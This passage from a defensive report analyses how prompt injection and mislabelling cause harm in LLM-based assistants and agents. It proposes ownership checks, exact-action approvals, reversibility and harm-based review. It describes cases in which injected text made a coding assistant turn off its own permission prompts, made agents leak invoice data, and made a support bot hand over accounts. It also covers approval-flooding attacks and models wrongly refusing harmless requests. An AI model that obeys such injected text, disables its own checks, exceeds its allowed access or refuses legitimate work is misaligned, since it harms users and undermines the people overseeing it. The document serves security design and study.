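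A wrong label can do more harm in another design, where an assistant sorts a user's files by having a separate model choose a category for each one. A hostile file can affect only its own treatment, but it can still end up in the wrong folder. This is only a nuisance if the file is a song, but it is dangerous if the file is a malicious program and colleagues trust the folder. Moving the program back helps only if nobody has opened it.

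An applicant who inflates their CV score can harm other applicants. If a separate model scores each CV, the applicant can change only their own score. But the recruiter sees only the highest-ranked candidates, so an inflated score can push an honest applicant off the list. The recruiter may notice the exaggeration when reading the CV, but has no reason to look for the applicant it displaced.

The most serious of these cases is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by displaying passages from the official leaflet. A user can manipulate the model into leaving out a contraindication, which is a warning about who should not take the medicine. Code that checks each quotation against the leaflet would not catch the omission, because every passage shown is genuine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat the leaflets as trusted, so the attacker is the user, who would mostly be deceiving themselves.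 But an ordinary mistake could hide the same warning from an honest patient, and correcting the answer later would not undo an injury.

### Requests that the system refuses or never passes on

A wrong label can also do harm by preventing an action. The model that Pandey and Bhujang tested on security logs couldn't run commands or delete evidence, but they point out that a wrong label could still delay the response to an intrusion or stop anyone from escalating it. When they asked the model to recommend a response using the bare prompt, forged authority made it advise analysts against acting on 34% of real attacks, and fake structure did so on 39%. With constrained output, forged authority still succeeded 20% of the time.

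The retailer could miss a warning in the same way. Suppose a customer writes that a stranger has changed the address on their order, and the model labels the message "order status". The program replies that the parcel is on its way. No employee sees the complaint, and it appears in the log as an answered question about a delivery.

Stricter filtering can also block honest messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a chatbot which accepts only messages similar to a list of approved requests will refuse honest ones its developers didn't foresee. If the retailer receives 100,000 honest messages a month and wrongly refuses 1% of them, it turns away 1,000 customers, several times the 150 who lost a parcel in the earlier example. Most of them lose a few minutes, but someone trying to report a theft may lose the order, so the retailer should count wrongful refusals separately for each kind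 of request.

### When one label decides what happens next

Some labels cause harm only indirectly, by changing what the system allows afterwards. Suppose the retailer adds the label "trade customer", which sends the conversation to a model that can read credit accounts and approve refunds of up to €2,000. If the classifier wrongly applies this label to an attacker's conversation, the attacker can then try to get a refund.

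The worst-case calculation from the section on design arguments therefore has to include later steps. Let $s$ be the system's current permissions, $Y(s)$ the outputs the code accepts under them, and $H(s,y)$ the immediate harm from output $y$. If $s_y$ stands for the permissions that follow, the worst total harm is

$$W(s) = \max_{y \in Y(s)} \left[ H(s,y) + W(s_y) \right],$$

with $W = 0$ once the task ends. For "trade customer", the immediate harm is €0 and the harm that may follow is at least €2,000. The retailer can remove this risk by having the code read the customer's type from the account record.

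A wrong label can do more harm when the system stores and reuses it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a system in which users set rules for kinds of action, such as never letting an agent spend money. A language model reads each tool's description and labels what the tool can do. The system keeps that label and uses it to choose the rule for every later call. In a test with no attacker, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The system let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Yan also had the model repeatedly label ten tools chosen for being hard to classify, and five of them received different action labels across runs.

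An action can also switch off a later check. Dongol analyses a published attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that had to ask permission before running commands but could edit project files freely, including one with a setting that turned off the permission requests. An instruction hidden in source code made the assistant change that setting and then run a command. Anyone who rated the severity of "edit a file" without considering the setting would have rated it far too low. The editor's developers have since made the assistant ask before it changes the project's settings.

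Harm can build up even when no step changes any permissions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains an injection, and the agent copies the full invoice records into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a check on that step alone finds no problem. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions, the share of tests in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

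### Permission and ownership checks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers never to give an agent more access than its user has, and to reduce that access further where possible. For the furniture chatbot, they consider a user who manipulates the model into returning another customer's order. The program can ask for that customer's credentials before it acts, or block access to other customers' data for the whole session. Either safeguard works even if the model mislabels the message, as long as ordinary code makes the decision.

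A recent case suggests what can happen without such a check. Hackers said they took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to change the accounts' email addresses, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*. They also said this failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, according to Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta's AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026).

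An ownership check stops a logged-in attacker from changing someone else's order, but it doesn't stop an attacker who writes a false delivery notice that the order's owner then forwards. If all 150 successful attacks arrived this way, the retailer would again lose €12,000.

### Limits on amounts and retries

A limit on retries helps against an attacker who concentrates on one target. If the retailer locks an account after three suspicious requests, the chance of at least one success falls from 96% to

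$$1 - 0.85^3 \approx 0.39.$$

But an attacker with 334 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts and expect about 150 successes. Per-transaction limits on money have a similar weakness, since the attacker can split a large payment into small ones.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, address this by adding up a user's recent actions. Their program, ASU, stands between an agent and its tools. It requires fresh approval once an agent has taken five actions or spent $200 within ten minutes, not counting read-only actions. Because a compromised agent can flood its user with requests until the user approves one, ASU also limits how many requests can wait at once and locks out an agent after three refusals. In simulations, flooding always succeeded without the limits and 45–60% of the time with them. Kodathala and colleagues assumed the rates at which the simulated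 user overlooked suspicious details, so these figures don't predict how often real people would approve a harmful request.

### Asking the user to confirm

The retailer needs both an ownership check and a confirmation step. A customer who forwards a false delivery notice will pass the ownership check because the order is theirs, but they may notice the unfamiliar address when asked to confirm and refuse the change. The ownership check is still necessary because an attacker logged in to their own account will confirm a change to someone else's order.

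The confirmation must describe the action that the code will carry out. European payment rules already require this for many online payments. The approval code is valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw, and any change to either cancels it. Kodathala and colleagues tested approvals that applied to a whole session. An attacker who changed the action after approval, or reused an approval, succeeded every time. Both attacks always failed under ASU, which ties each approval to one exact action.

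Who writes the approval question also matters, because a compromised agent describing its own action can leave out the hidden recipient of an email. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 current language models approve or refuse such requests. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when ordinary code had written out the action. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests that code had written out, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text instead of real content. The retailer's code should therefore fill in "Send order 48213 to 9 Mill Lane?" from the record it is about to use.

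People are less reliable. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
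| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra gain from organizing it around the consequence could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each kind of prompt. If these rates applied to the retailer's 150 forwarded notices, people shown a short description would still let through about 82 thefts, worth €6,600, and people shown the best prompt about 36, worth €2,900. An unfamiliar address may be easier to spot than the violations in the study, many of which depended on earlier steps.

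Yan's experiment had a similar result with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it sometimes tried to go beyond its instructions. Those who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 such attempts, or 40%. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed, while only a third let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

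Another group in the experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions, and then approved 133 of the 199 requests that followed. Their own rules determined which requests they saw, so the two groups' approval rates aren't strictly comparable.

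### Making actions reversible

A retailer can also reduce $L_y$, the loss from each wrong action, by leaving time to undo it. Suppose it holds every redirected order for a day and notifies the customer. If 60% of the victims object in time, the 150 thefts fall to 60 and the loss falls from €12,000 to €4,800. The notice must go to contact details that nobody could have changed in the same conversation, or the attacker will receive it. The hold also delays honest customers' redirected orders by a day.

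Delay works for parcels and bank transfers because somebody can stop them. Sending an email or disclosing data has to be checked first, because nobody can recall an email after the recipient has read it or make leaked data secret again.

### Why low confidence is a poor alarm

Referring low-confidence decisions to a person catches some accidental mistakes, because an unusual or ambiguous message often produces close scores. It does little against text that also raises the model's confidence, as Yao and colleagues' forged note claiming certainty did.

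Stated confidence gives little warning even without such a note. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that language models almost always expressed high confidence, whatever the input. However, their stated confidence shifted greatly when phrases added to the prompt asked for a different level. Measuring confidence from inside a model may not solve the problem. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked models that read both images and text, and changed their confidence without changing a single character of the answer. None of the confidence measures it tested remained both informative and robust.

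In Yan's permission system, only 3 of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold for human review. Referring these cases reduced the share of tools that wrongly escaped a "never" rule from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model was confident in the mistakes that remained.

It makes more sense to choose which outputs to review by how much harm a mistake could do. The retailer could send every address change on an expensive order to an employee, however confident the model is, and let order-status questions through without review. Pandey and Bhujang suggest a similar approach for security alerts. They would let a model recommend doing nothing only when code can check the evidence for that recommendation, and would treat its output on the most serious alerts as advice.

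### Why reviewers approve bad actions

Sending a case to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer examines it, and reviewers' attention seems to fade. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

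The agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits the idea that they were checking less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of the same risk, that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions.

Poor approval prompts add to the risk. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, with little to help the user judge it. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and files. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt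 did not make the action's effect clear.

Each extra referral therefore means employees review the others less carefully. A retailer that sends employees 20 address changes a day can expect them to check each one more carefully than if it sent 2,000. This is another reason to refer only the actions that could do serious harm.

### Measuring loss instead of success

Few experiments measure how much harm an attack does. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) observes that most of the agent-security benchmarks it reviews use attack success rate as their main measure, and that this rate combines failures at different stages. For example, a model may follow a hostile instruction, but a later check may block the action. For the retailer, those two stages are $p_y$ and $c_y$, and a single rate can't show which of them needs improvement.

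An average over different tasks hides the same kind of difference. NIST recommends looking at attack results for each task as well as the overall rate. A system that resists 95% of attacks may still allow serious harm if the 5% that succeed all involve payments.

Some researchers have begun to measure the damage. In their tests of AI agents that analyse databases, Wang and colleagues recorded how widely an unauthorised action took effect, how close a falsified figure came to its target, and how much extra time and computing an attack used. They turned these measurements into success rates by setting thresholds. For instance, an attack meant to waste resources counted as successful if it used more than five times as many as an ordinary request. A developer who has the original measurements can set a different threshold or estimate the harm directly.

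The choice of measure can change which attack looks most dangerous. In *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared false entries in the stored memory of AI agents. They measured loss as the share of a task's requirements that the agent failed to meet. Compared with choosing entries at random, choosing those that succeeded most often raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points but the loss caused by the attack by only 1.3 points. Choosing entries by the damage they did raised that loss by 10 points. A developer who first blocked the attacks with the highest success rates could therefore leave the most damaging ones in place.
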